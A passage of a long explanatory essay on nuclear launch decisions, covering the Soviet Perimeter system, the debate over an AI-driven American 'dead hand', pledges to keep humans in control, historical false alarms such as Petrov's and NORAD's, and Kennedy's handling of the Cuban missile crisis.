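| Podvig | Relay orders by rocket | Someone has to assess the situation; how much freedom the crew has is unknown |

An internal document from 1985 suggests that Perimeter was not fully automatic. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the document, in which Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. Leaders would activate this system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary." Perimeter entered service that year, and Belyakov is unlikely to have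 made this complaint if it had already been fully automatic. The document also fits Yarynich's statement that the high command had rejected several designs that needed no human involvement.

Perimeter was therefore probably semi-automatic, but its crew might not have used their right to refuse. The officers would have been in a bunker with a short checklist, surrounded by signs that their country had been destroyed. Yarynich called them a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might see no point in adding to the destruction. When Thompson asked what he would have done in their place, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

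### What is known of Perimeter today

Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was operational. Viktor Yesin, who commanded the same forces in the 1990s, more recently described it as improved and functioning. Neither statement shows how ready it is or how much of it is automatic. Thompson said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it was still in place in 2009 but on lower alert.

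Russia's published nuclear doctrine has changed since Perimeter was built. In 2020 it began to allow Russia to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles had been launched against the country or its allies, which implies that launch on warning is possible. Podvig thinks the text may be meant to make attackers less certain, and that the basic procedures have probably stayed the same because the reasons for waiting have not changed.

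### Did Perimeter make war less likely?

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov say that Perimeter was built to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. If retaliation was certain, nobody in Moscow needed to launch because of an ambiguous radar signal. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists." Leaders could switch Perimeter on, wait, and switch it off if the warning proved false. The argument is sound, if incomplete, because an explosion at home is much easier to confirm than a distant missile launch.

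How much this helps depends on how dangerous waiting would otherwise be. Suppose the leaders think that launching on a false alarm would be as bad as failing to answer a real attack. If they would certainly lose the ability to retaliate by waiting, they should launch as soon as they think a real attack is more likely than not. If Perimeter cuts the chance of losing that ability to 20 percent, they should wait unless they are more than 83 percent sure the attack is real. But if the chance was only 30 percent without Perimeter, their threshold would already have been 77 percent, so the system raises it only slightly.

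Beudot writes that Soviet policy before Perimeter was launch on warning. If so, the system's benefit was large. But in Podvig's more detailed account, Soviet procedures already relied on waiting for explosions, and planners expected enough missiles to survive. An estimate in one Soviet document was that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders would have worried mainly about whether anyone could still send the order, which was the problem Perimeter addressed. That worry probably grew after December 1983, when the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Thompson reports that Soviet planners then expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact.

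No public record shows a Soviet leader holding back in a crisis because of Perimeter. The best-known Soviet false alarm happened in September 1983, more than a year before the system went on duty, so Perimeter can't explain why nobody launched that night. The claim that it had a calming effect is based on accounts of how it was supposed to work, given by a man who helped build it and an official who defended it.

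A false trigger would require several things to go wrong at once, but a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether an accident or an attack by a third country, could both set off the sensors and cut the line to the General Staff. The remaining safeguards would be that the leaders might not have switched the system on and that the crew might refuse to launch. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, when misreadings are most dangerous. Surviving leaders could have treated one explosion as an accident, but an isolated crew would have had much less information to judge by. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, though clearly higher in a crisis.

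Perimeter could still have its effect on Soviet leaders while it was secret, since they were the only ones who needed to know about it, but secrecy removed any effect on the United States. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter, and the Soviet military had not even told its own chief arms negotiator. Thompson attributes the silence partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. The danger of hiding such a commitment was that American planners might have attacked the Soviet leadership in the hope of paralyzing its forces, and instead set off a launch by everything that survived. Belyakov's automatic system would have been more rigid, but he proposed to announce it.

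### The American counterpart

The United States also had command rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System. They would have broadcast a recorded order to bomber, submarine and missile crews, who would still have had to carry it out, whereas Perimeter's rockets sent their orders directly to the missiles. The United States also built sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world, but according to Thompson it never combined them with the rockets into an automatic system, because it feared accidents. It relied more on people, and from 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, whose crew could give the launch order if the command centers on the ground were destroyed. The United States told the Soviet Union about the aircraft, so they could also help deter an attack.

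The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) contrasts the "human safeguards" that American officials relied on after false alarms with Perimeter, which may have minimized them. Blair thought the two systems were more alike. He regarded advance delegation as America's own doomsday machine, which used less equipment but gave more people the authority to launch. American commanders could retaliate on much the same evidence that Perimeter used, which was lost contact with national leaders and nuclear explosions at home. The Soviet design gave individual officers less discretion before an attack, since nobody in the bunker had any authority until the leadership switched the system on.

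### The 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. They saw three other options, each with serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, adopt a policy of preemption, or put its adversaries under the same time pressure in the hope that they would negotiate.

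Under their fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct it. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. Perimeter waits for explosions and then leaves a choice to a crew, so its defenders can say that it gives leaders time. That is the best argument for Perimeter, but it does not support the American system, which would automate the response to a warning.

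O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the new weapons had changed little. Over long distances, hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles and so give more warning, and submarines had been able to threaten Washington with cruise missiles for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, ready to retaliate. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with a real crisis, when an enemy would feed false data to sensors and destroy communications. Better software has since weakened part of this objection, but no program can recover information from sensors that have been fed false data or destroyed. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, letters of last resort, and aerial refueling for the president's aircraft.

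Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also opposed the idea. He wanted AI throughout the military except in nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, wanted the opposite, an option to delay the response, which he argued would make everyone safer.

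Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had attacked a straw man, since the proposal included AI as only one of four options and its title was meant to provoke. He wrote that people also make mistakes under stress, and that layers of safeguards had prevented disaster without requiring any individual to be perfect. He expected the same approach to work for AI. But extra safeguards take time, and the purpose of the proposal was to save time.

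### Official statements on human control

Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep people in control. In a 2022 United Nations working paper, the United States, Britain and France pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a November 2024 agreement between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. That agreement is nonbinding, and Russia is a party to neither statement. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, but that the AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

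These promises rule out less than they seem to. Perimeter, as Yarynich describes it, would satisfy a rule that a person must make the final decision, and so would Eisenhower's delegation to his commanders. The 2022 wording is stricter because it also covers the actions that inform a decision. Shanahan considers the use of AI in those actions the more neglected problem. He found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he expected it to enter the surrounding intelligence and surveillance systems, where it could shape leaders' beliefs without their knowledge. People under pressure also tend to trust machines too much. Like Perimeter's crew, a president acting on a false picture assembled by software could be free to refuse to launch but have little reason to refuse.

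## Records of nuclear false alarms: how people stopped launch-on-warning systems

Since 1960, warning systems have falsely indicated nuclear attacks many times, and each time people decided not to retaliate. The danger of such an error depends largely on how long a government can safely wait before deciding whether to retaliate.

Under launch on warning, a government fires its missiles when sensors report an attack. PD-59 included this as an option. Launch under attack usually means waiting for firmer evidence, such as radar tracks or the first explosions, but still firing before most of the warheads arrive. The terms overlap, because American officials have also used "launch under attack" for a launch before the first impact. A government that rides out an attack retaliates afterwards with whatever weapons survive.

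The times below follow from the National Security Archive's figures for the American sensors of the late 1960s and 1970s.

| Policy | Evidence before launch | Time left, land-based missiles | Time left, submarine missiles near the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | The first sensor report | 25 to 30 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Launch under attack | Radar tracks or first explosions | About 15 minutes or less | Little or none |
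| Riding out the attack | The attack itself | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

A president would get only part of this time, because officers first have to assess the warning, and the order then has to reach the crews while they can still carry it out. Robert Gates, who worked on Jimmy Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes. Waiting until after an attack to retaliate removes the deadline, but only if enough weapons and communications survive, which is the problem Perimeter addressed.

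### How American officers checked a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated a pair of false alarms in June 1980, gives the best public description of the American system. The system looked for two physical signs of an attack. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it came from a Soviet silo. Comparing the two can reveal a false alarm from either one, because a natural heat source leaves no track on radar and falling space debris has no launch for a satellite to detect.

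Four command posts watched for an attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analyzed the data from all the sensors and sent its results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's command center and a backup center in Maryland. The satellites and the main submarine-warning radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers at the other three could notice if NORAD's computers reported something the sensors had not detected.

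If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts conferred by telephone at one of three levels:

1. In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated the data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
2. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could start measures to protect bombers and command aircraft.
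3. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences, on matters such as repositioned sensors, and 78 conferences on possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Only four incidents in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

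On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the call about it at four in the morning. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have raised the alert and brought in Brzezinski and the secretary of defense, Harold Brown. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found it chilling to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes." He wrote that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

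The March 1980 conference concerned real missiles, which Soviet submarines were test-firing near the Kuril Islands. The area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to roll.

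Officers had handled earlier errors in the same way. In 1960, a radar in Greenland signaled an attack after picking up echoes from the moon. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of the warnings.

### The exercise data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack (1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's account). NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had got into the live warning display. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, there was "no mistaking the signatures of an all-out nuclear attack," and the same picture appeared at all four command posts.

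The satellites and radars showed no missiles. Brown told Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon spotted anomalies within 60 seconds, according to the explanation Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars built to detect them were working normally and had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off. The president's command aircraft also took off, without the president on board.

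Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert as well. Brown wrote in his memorandum that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no increased alert for any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) describes a full alert of both forces. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he also had reason to reassure the president. According to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the memorandum "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. Carter wrote on his copy that the incident had been a serious mistake and that Brown should have told him immediately.

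The timing is also uncertain. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway." That is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes, or with the fact that nobody called a missile attack conference, which such a conclusion would have required.

NORAD never fully established the cause. Its staff had seen the danger of testing software on the live computers and asked for a separate system, but the request failed for lack of money. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, still could not say whether the fault had been human, mechanical or both. He assured the Air Force that strict safeguards would prevent a repeat, but a different fault caused more alarms within three months.

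### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines, as his instructions required after any indication of an attack. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet silos. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

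Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognized the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce and differed from post to post. The fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon also stresses that the sensors connected directly to the command posts gave no sign of hostile missiles.

The Pentagon duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically started protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. This was a harmless example of a prepared routine continuing after the reason for it had gone.

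The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent integrated circuit failed and randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's officers could not see the mistake because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC crews started their engines again. This time officers did not escalate to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), and the president's command aircraft did not move.

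NORAD changed the format of the test message, added error checks and installed a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. By September, NORAD had the beginnings of a separate test center like the one it had earlier been refused.

### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Gates's memoirs. In his version, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 to say that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, and he did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

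Later evidence suggests that the date is wrong. Kimball places the call on 3 June 1980, when the alarm began at 2:26 a.m. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a press summary, says that the November alert came in the morning and that officials did not think it urgent enough to notify senior leaders. The National Security Archive quotes Odom as having monitored the conference call on the night of the June alarm and found it "eerie." The figure of 2,200 also fits June, when the faulty circuit was turning zeros into 2s, although that fault could not have produced 250.

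The call therefore probably took place in June, but its details are secondhand. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and neither Brown's explanation of the November alarm nor the senators' report on June mentions the call. If the story is accurate, a false alarm came close to reaching the president, but not close to causing a launch. Brzezinski could decide whether to wake Carter, but he had no authority to order retaliation.

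### Petrov in 1983 and Yeltsin in 1995

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defense forces, was on duty at the control center for the early-warning satellites on 26 September 1983. The system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. Petrov doubted the warning, partly because the satellite system was new and he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm before he could be certain, and no confirming evidence arrived. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of missile motors.

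Petrov had no authority to launch anything and could decide only what to tell his superiors, though many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Under the procedure Podvig describes, a report of an attack would have gone to the top leaders, and the General Staff would normally have waited for explosions before firing. Petrov spared those leaders a decision they would have had to make in minutes, with no way of checking the warning he had doubted. No one knows what they would have decided. Relations with Washington were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks before.

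The Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 reached higher in the chain of command. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a missile fired from an American submarine, perhaps meant to blind Russia's defenses with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

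President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase linked him to his military commanders. Unlike Petrov, Yeltsin could authorize a launch. He could also wait, and the operators soon saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia. The alert lasted about eight minutes and the flight about 24. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating. Yeltsin had strong reasons to doubt the warning, because relations with the United States were good and a war was unlikely to begin with a single rocket.

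### How likely is a warning to be real?

Officers who receive a warning need to know how likely an attack was before the warning, as well as how reliable the sensors are. The four threat assessment conferences allow a rough calculation. Suppose a real attack would trigger a conference 99 percent of the time, and other events trigger four every 18 months, whether or not there is a crisis.

In an ordinary year with a 1-in-1,000 chance of attack, the expected number of real alerts is 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099, and the expected number of false alerts is 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67. Only about 0.04 percent of alerts, or 1 in 2,700, would therefore be real.

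Suppose instead that the chance of attack during a single week of crisis is 1 in 10. The expected number of real alerts that week is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and the expected number of false alerts, at 4 every 78 weeks, is 4 ÷ 78 = 0.051. The same alert would then mean a real attack about 66 percent of the time.

The chances of attack are invented, and the alert rate is uncertain. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, records the third threat assessment conference of that year on 21 June, which implies a rate more than twice the later one. At that rate, the chance that an alert in the crisis week means an attack falls to about 45 percent. A crisis might also produce more false alerts, because forces move and operators look harder for signs of an attack. If it produced ten times as many, an alert would mean an attack only 16 percent of the time. A government would not know which rate applied until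 after the crisis.

A second sensor changes the result much more. Suppose an independent radar misses only 1 percent of real attacks and almost never confirms a false one. If the radar is working and detects nothing, the 66 percent drops to about 2 percent. This is why the lack of detections by other sensors was so persuasive in 1979 and 1980. But the check takes time, and it fails if both sensors share a fault or if the enemy has destroyed one of them.

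The decision to launch depends as much on the need to launch early as on the probability that the attack is real. Under the thresholds worked out for Perimeter, leaders who would certainly lose their ability to retaliate if they waited would launch at a 66 percent probability, and they would be wrong about one time in three. Leaders with only a 20 percent chance of losing that ability would not launch on the same alert, because their threshold is 83 percent.

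### Did the system work, or was it lucky?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. The machines had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it," so in their view the system as a whole had worked. They defended the decision to start the bombers' engines as prudent, because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape, and sending them to attack would have taken many further decisions by senior leaders. Brown drew much the same conclusion from the November alarm.

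Scott Sagan disputed this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), where he compared two views of dangerous technology. One holds that good organizations can run it almost without accidents through training, backup equipment and learning from mistakes. The other, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in *Normal Accidents*, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and that leave little time to intervene. Sagan found that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's view better.

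Sagan applied this to the false alarms, according to a summary by the National Security Archive. He argued that the outcome could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the computer errors, or if tense relations with Moscow had made officers jumpier. He also argued that defense officials learned less than they should have because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the deeper fault in the design of the command system. A coincidence with missile tests was plausible, since the Soviet test launches that caused the March 1980 conference came less than three months before the chip failed.

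Sagan also described a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, the last day of the crisis's most dangerous phase, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. A test tape simulating such a launch had been running when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for an attack. The warning left almost no time to respond, and the absence of an explosion near Tampa showed that it was false. American procedures did not require anyone to launch before an impact. The same mistake would have been far more dangerous with a missile force that depended on launching before impact.

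Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, believed safeguards weakened when American war planning added an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s, because the older practice had required confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Officers could still reject a false warning, but a president who received one would have less time to ask for proof.

The records support the senators in one important respect, because the checks that exposed the errors were part of the design, and whether the radars showed missiles did not depend on the political climate. But the 1979 and 1980 alarms were easy tests of those checks. The false numbers in June 1980 were random and inconsistent, and in both years the satellites and radars kept working and agreed with each other. None of these alarms came when American leaders already expected an attack. Petrov rejected an alarm that came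 at a tense time, but he was one man relying partly on a guess about how an American attack would look.

The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognized the June data as false, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with similar stray data. Their verdict leaves that question open. Training officers to distrust their screens strengthens negative control, the protection against wrongful use, but may weaken positive control, the assurance that a legitimate order gets through. As part of their answer, the senators wanted the officers who judge whether the country is under attack to remain separate from those who respond.

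Each side's false alarms also worried the other. After the November 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger." The notes to Odom in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* show that Brezhnev was disturbed by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown. Odom saw the message as the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Moscow had grounds for concern and was troubled by American complacency. The two governments had signed a protocol on nuclear emergency messages in 1976 (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022), but Brezhnev's complaint came five days after the alarm. When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain of alerts,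 a defense official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### Which states can launch on warning in 2026

The United States and Russia both have land-based missiles that can launch within minutes of an order, and the satellites and radars needed to launch on warning. Since 2022, American policy has been to keep the option of launching during an attack but not to rely on it, because submarines would survive to retaliate. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine keeps the 2020 provision that allows for nuclear use on reliable data of a missile launch. China appears to be moving toward launch on warning too. The U.S. Defense Department has reported that China is building warning satellites, radars and missile silos for what Chinese sources call an early-warning counterstrike.

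Britain and France rely mainly on submarines, which can wait before launching. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not known to have a launch-on-warning posture. However, a 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy endangers the country's command system, which is closer to the idea behind Perimeter than to launch-on-warning. Every nuclear state keeps its launch procedures secret, so outsiders infer them from doctrine, official statements and visible construction.

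Blair and others proposed taking American and Russian land-based missiles off high alert, for example by requiring crews to spend hours or days preparing them for launch. This would give people time to discover that a warning was false before any missile could be launched. Opponents reply that in a crisis each side might rush to make its missiles ready again, and that the side that started first would gain an advantage. Such a race would bring back some of the danger of mobilization in 1914, unless both sides had enough weapons at sea to make it pointless.

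## Recorded deliberations: how options were kept open in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, President Kennedy had almost two weeks to decide what to do about Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, whereas the officers who rejected false alarms had only minutes to compare one sensor with another. Kennedy spent much of that time putting off steps he could not take back. He also secretly recorded the meetings of his advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. The recordings are better evidence than the memoirs that made the crisis famous, because almost no one in the room except Kennedy knew about the microphones.

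### The warnings of September

Kennedy had narrowed his choices before he knew of any ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba. Soviet ships carried weapons there all summer, and Republican senators accused him of timidity. On 4 September he announced that American intelligence had found anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba but no ground-to-ground missiles or other offensive weapons. He added that "were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise," as quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. On 13 September, in a statement published by The American Presidency Project, he promised to do "whatever must be done" if Cuba became a significant offensive base for the Soviet Union.

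The warnings came too late to deter the deployment. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), a review of the scholarship, reports that Soviet leaders had approved it in May and that the first medium-range missiles reached Cuba on 9 September. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, responded to the first warning by sending extra nuclear warheads for short-range weapons that could destroy an invasion force. American planes did not photograph the missile sites until 14 October. Officials afraid of losing a U-2 spy plane had kept flights away from the middle of the island for five weeks.

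On 16 October, the day he learned of the missiles, Kennedy told ExComm, "Last month I should have said we don't care." The historian Barton Bernstein, who quotes the remark in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, writes that Kennedy, his defense secretary Robert McNamara and his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy all thought the missiles made little military difference. But Kennedy believed the risks would grow if he did nothing after saying he would not allow the missiles. He was therefore largely defending his own commitment. Bundy later admitted, in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, that nobody in September had thought about what to do if the Soviet Union ignored the warnings.

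### Why Kennedy chose a quarantine

Kennedy leaned toward an air strike at first. On 21 October, the general who would have commanded it told him that even a large attack would destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles. At that rate, if all 36 planned medium-range missiles had arrived, two to four would have survived. The strike would also have killed Soviet soldiers and left Khrushchev little time to do anything except retaliate.

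A naval blockade, which the administration called a quarantine, was easier to adjust. At first it stopped only offensive weapons. Kennedy could tighten it by adding petroleum, delay it by letting a ship through, or lift it, and he could still order the air strike later. JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) shows McNamara planning beyond the first step on 20 October. He cited an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would not use force to push its ships through. He expected to have to offer something in return for removal of the Soviet missiles, such as withdrawing American missiles from Turkey and Italy, and he opposed an ultimatum threatening an air strike as too risky.

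The quarantine still committed Kennedy to a good deal, because he announced it on television on 22 October together with a demand that the missiles be removed. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, a study of the crisis as coercive diplomacy, he realized that any public demand would put Khrushchev's prestige at stake and might push both sides into "rigid postures." Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, had advised trying secret diplomacy first, since the quarantine would still be available if it failed. Bernstein laments that ExComm dismissed this advice so easily. But waiting was also risky, because Soviet crews were working on the missile sites day and night. The sociologist David Gibson, whose analysis of the recordings Morgan summarizes, argues that ExComm reached agreement on the blockade partly by ceasing to discuss one of its risks, that the United States might later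 have to bomb missiles that had become operational.

Kennedy used the freedom the quarantine gave him. The Navy wanted to intercept ships 800 miles from Cuba, but he moved the line in to 500 miles at the British ambassador's suggestion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. ExComm expected to stop the freighter Kimovsk first. By 25 October, apparently only tankers were still on course, according to an intelligence note in the Department of State's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. The Navy asked one of them, the Bucharest, what it was carrying and let it pass when it reported petroleum.

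Another tanker, the Graznyy, approached on 27 October, after Khrushchev had said his ships would stay away. JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records that Kennedy was willing to let it through if it crossed the line, but no Soviet-bloc ship after it. He had aides tell U Thant, the United Nations secretary-general, where the tanker was so that U Thant could remind Moscow of its promise. Kennedy left the final decision until the next day.

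### The rule for a lost U-2

On 23 October, ExComm settled in advance what to do if someone shot down U-2. JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) gives the plan:

1. Military channels would inform the president.
2. If hostile action had clearly caused the loss, his advisers expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the anti-aircraft missile site most likely to be responsible.
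3. If the president was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear, McNamara could order the strike himself.
4. If the attacks continued, the United States would probably have to put all of Cuba's anti-aircraft missiles out of action. ExComm did not definitely decide this.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had discussed the same question that morning. Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JSC meetings, October 23* (1962) shows that they would have kept flying after a first loss. They would have considered whether losses were becoming unacceptable only after a second loss, and if so, they would have attacked every site. The White House rule called for a smaller but much faster response.

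A missile shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba on 27 October and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) contains an abridged transcript of ExComm's discussion of the news. Kennedy called it an escalation. CIA director John McCone wanted to send Khrushchev a violent protest. Bundy asked whether they could hit the site that night, and McNamara answered that it was too late in the day. McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to destroy it in the morning, and the group began discussing whether to announce the reprisal beforehand.

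The late hour therefore prevented an immediate strike at least as much as restraint did. Over the evening, Kennedy talked himself out of the morning strike. He pointed out that destroying one site would leave the next U-2 exposed to all the others. He also saw no use in firing at single anti-aircraft guns, and he was waiting for Khrushchev to answer an offer he had just sent. At the nine o'clock meeting he said, "I think we ought to keep tomorrow clean." If the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes on Sunday and no satisfactory answer came, he would consider a much larger strike on Monday, against all the anti-aircraft missile sites.

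The delay mattered because the Americans had misread the attack. They believed Soviet crews operated the missiles, and a State Department official, U. Alexis Johnson, said that when a Russian crew fired it was "not any accident." But Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to shoot at U-2s. According to Morgan, the crew feared the plane's photographs would guide an invasion and called headquarters, where a deputy authorized the shot in the absence of the commander, General Issa Pliyev. The Soviet defense minister later told Pliyev that the shooting had been "too hasty." An American strike under the rule would have killed Soviet soldiers for something Moscow had prohibited, while Khrushchev was considering Kennedy's offer.

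Kennedy could set the rule aside with few consequences because the Soviets had never heard of it. Washington had said publicly only that it would enforce its right to fly over Cuba, so the specific threat to the site could not have discouraged its crew from firing.

### The missiles in Turkey

The United States had 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which were obsolete and easy to attack. If American forces struck Cuba, the Soviet Union might bomb the Jupiters, and the missile crews might think a general war had started. On 22 October, the day Turkish crews took over the first launch site, Kennedy insisted on a new order to the Americans who controlled the warheads. They were not to let anyone fire the missiles without his specific authority, even after an attack, and were to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried. The Joint Chiefs thought the standing orders already covered this, but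 the recording of that day's meeting shows that Kennedy was unwilling to rely on their assurance.

McNamara wanted to go further. On 27 October he warned that an attack on Cuba would probably lead to a Soviet attack on the Jupiter missiles. NATO would then have to respond, at a minimum by striking Soviet ships or naval bases in the Black Sea, which he called "damned dangerous." Moltke had predicted a similar chain of events in July 1914 to press for an early decision on war. McNamara instead proposed to break the chain by disarming the Jupiters before the United States attacked Cuba and covering their targets with submarines. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why, if they were willing to give the missiles up, they did not simply trade them.

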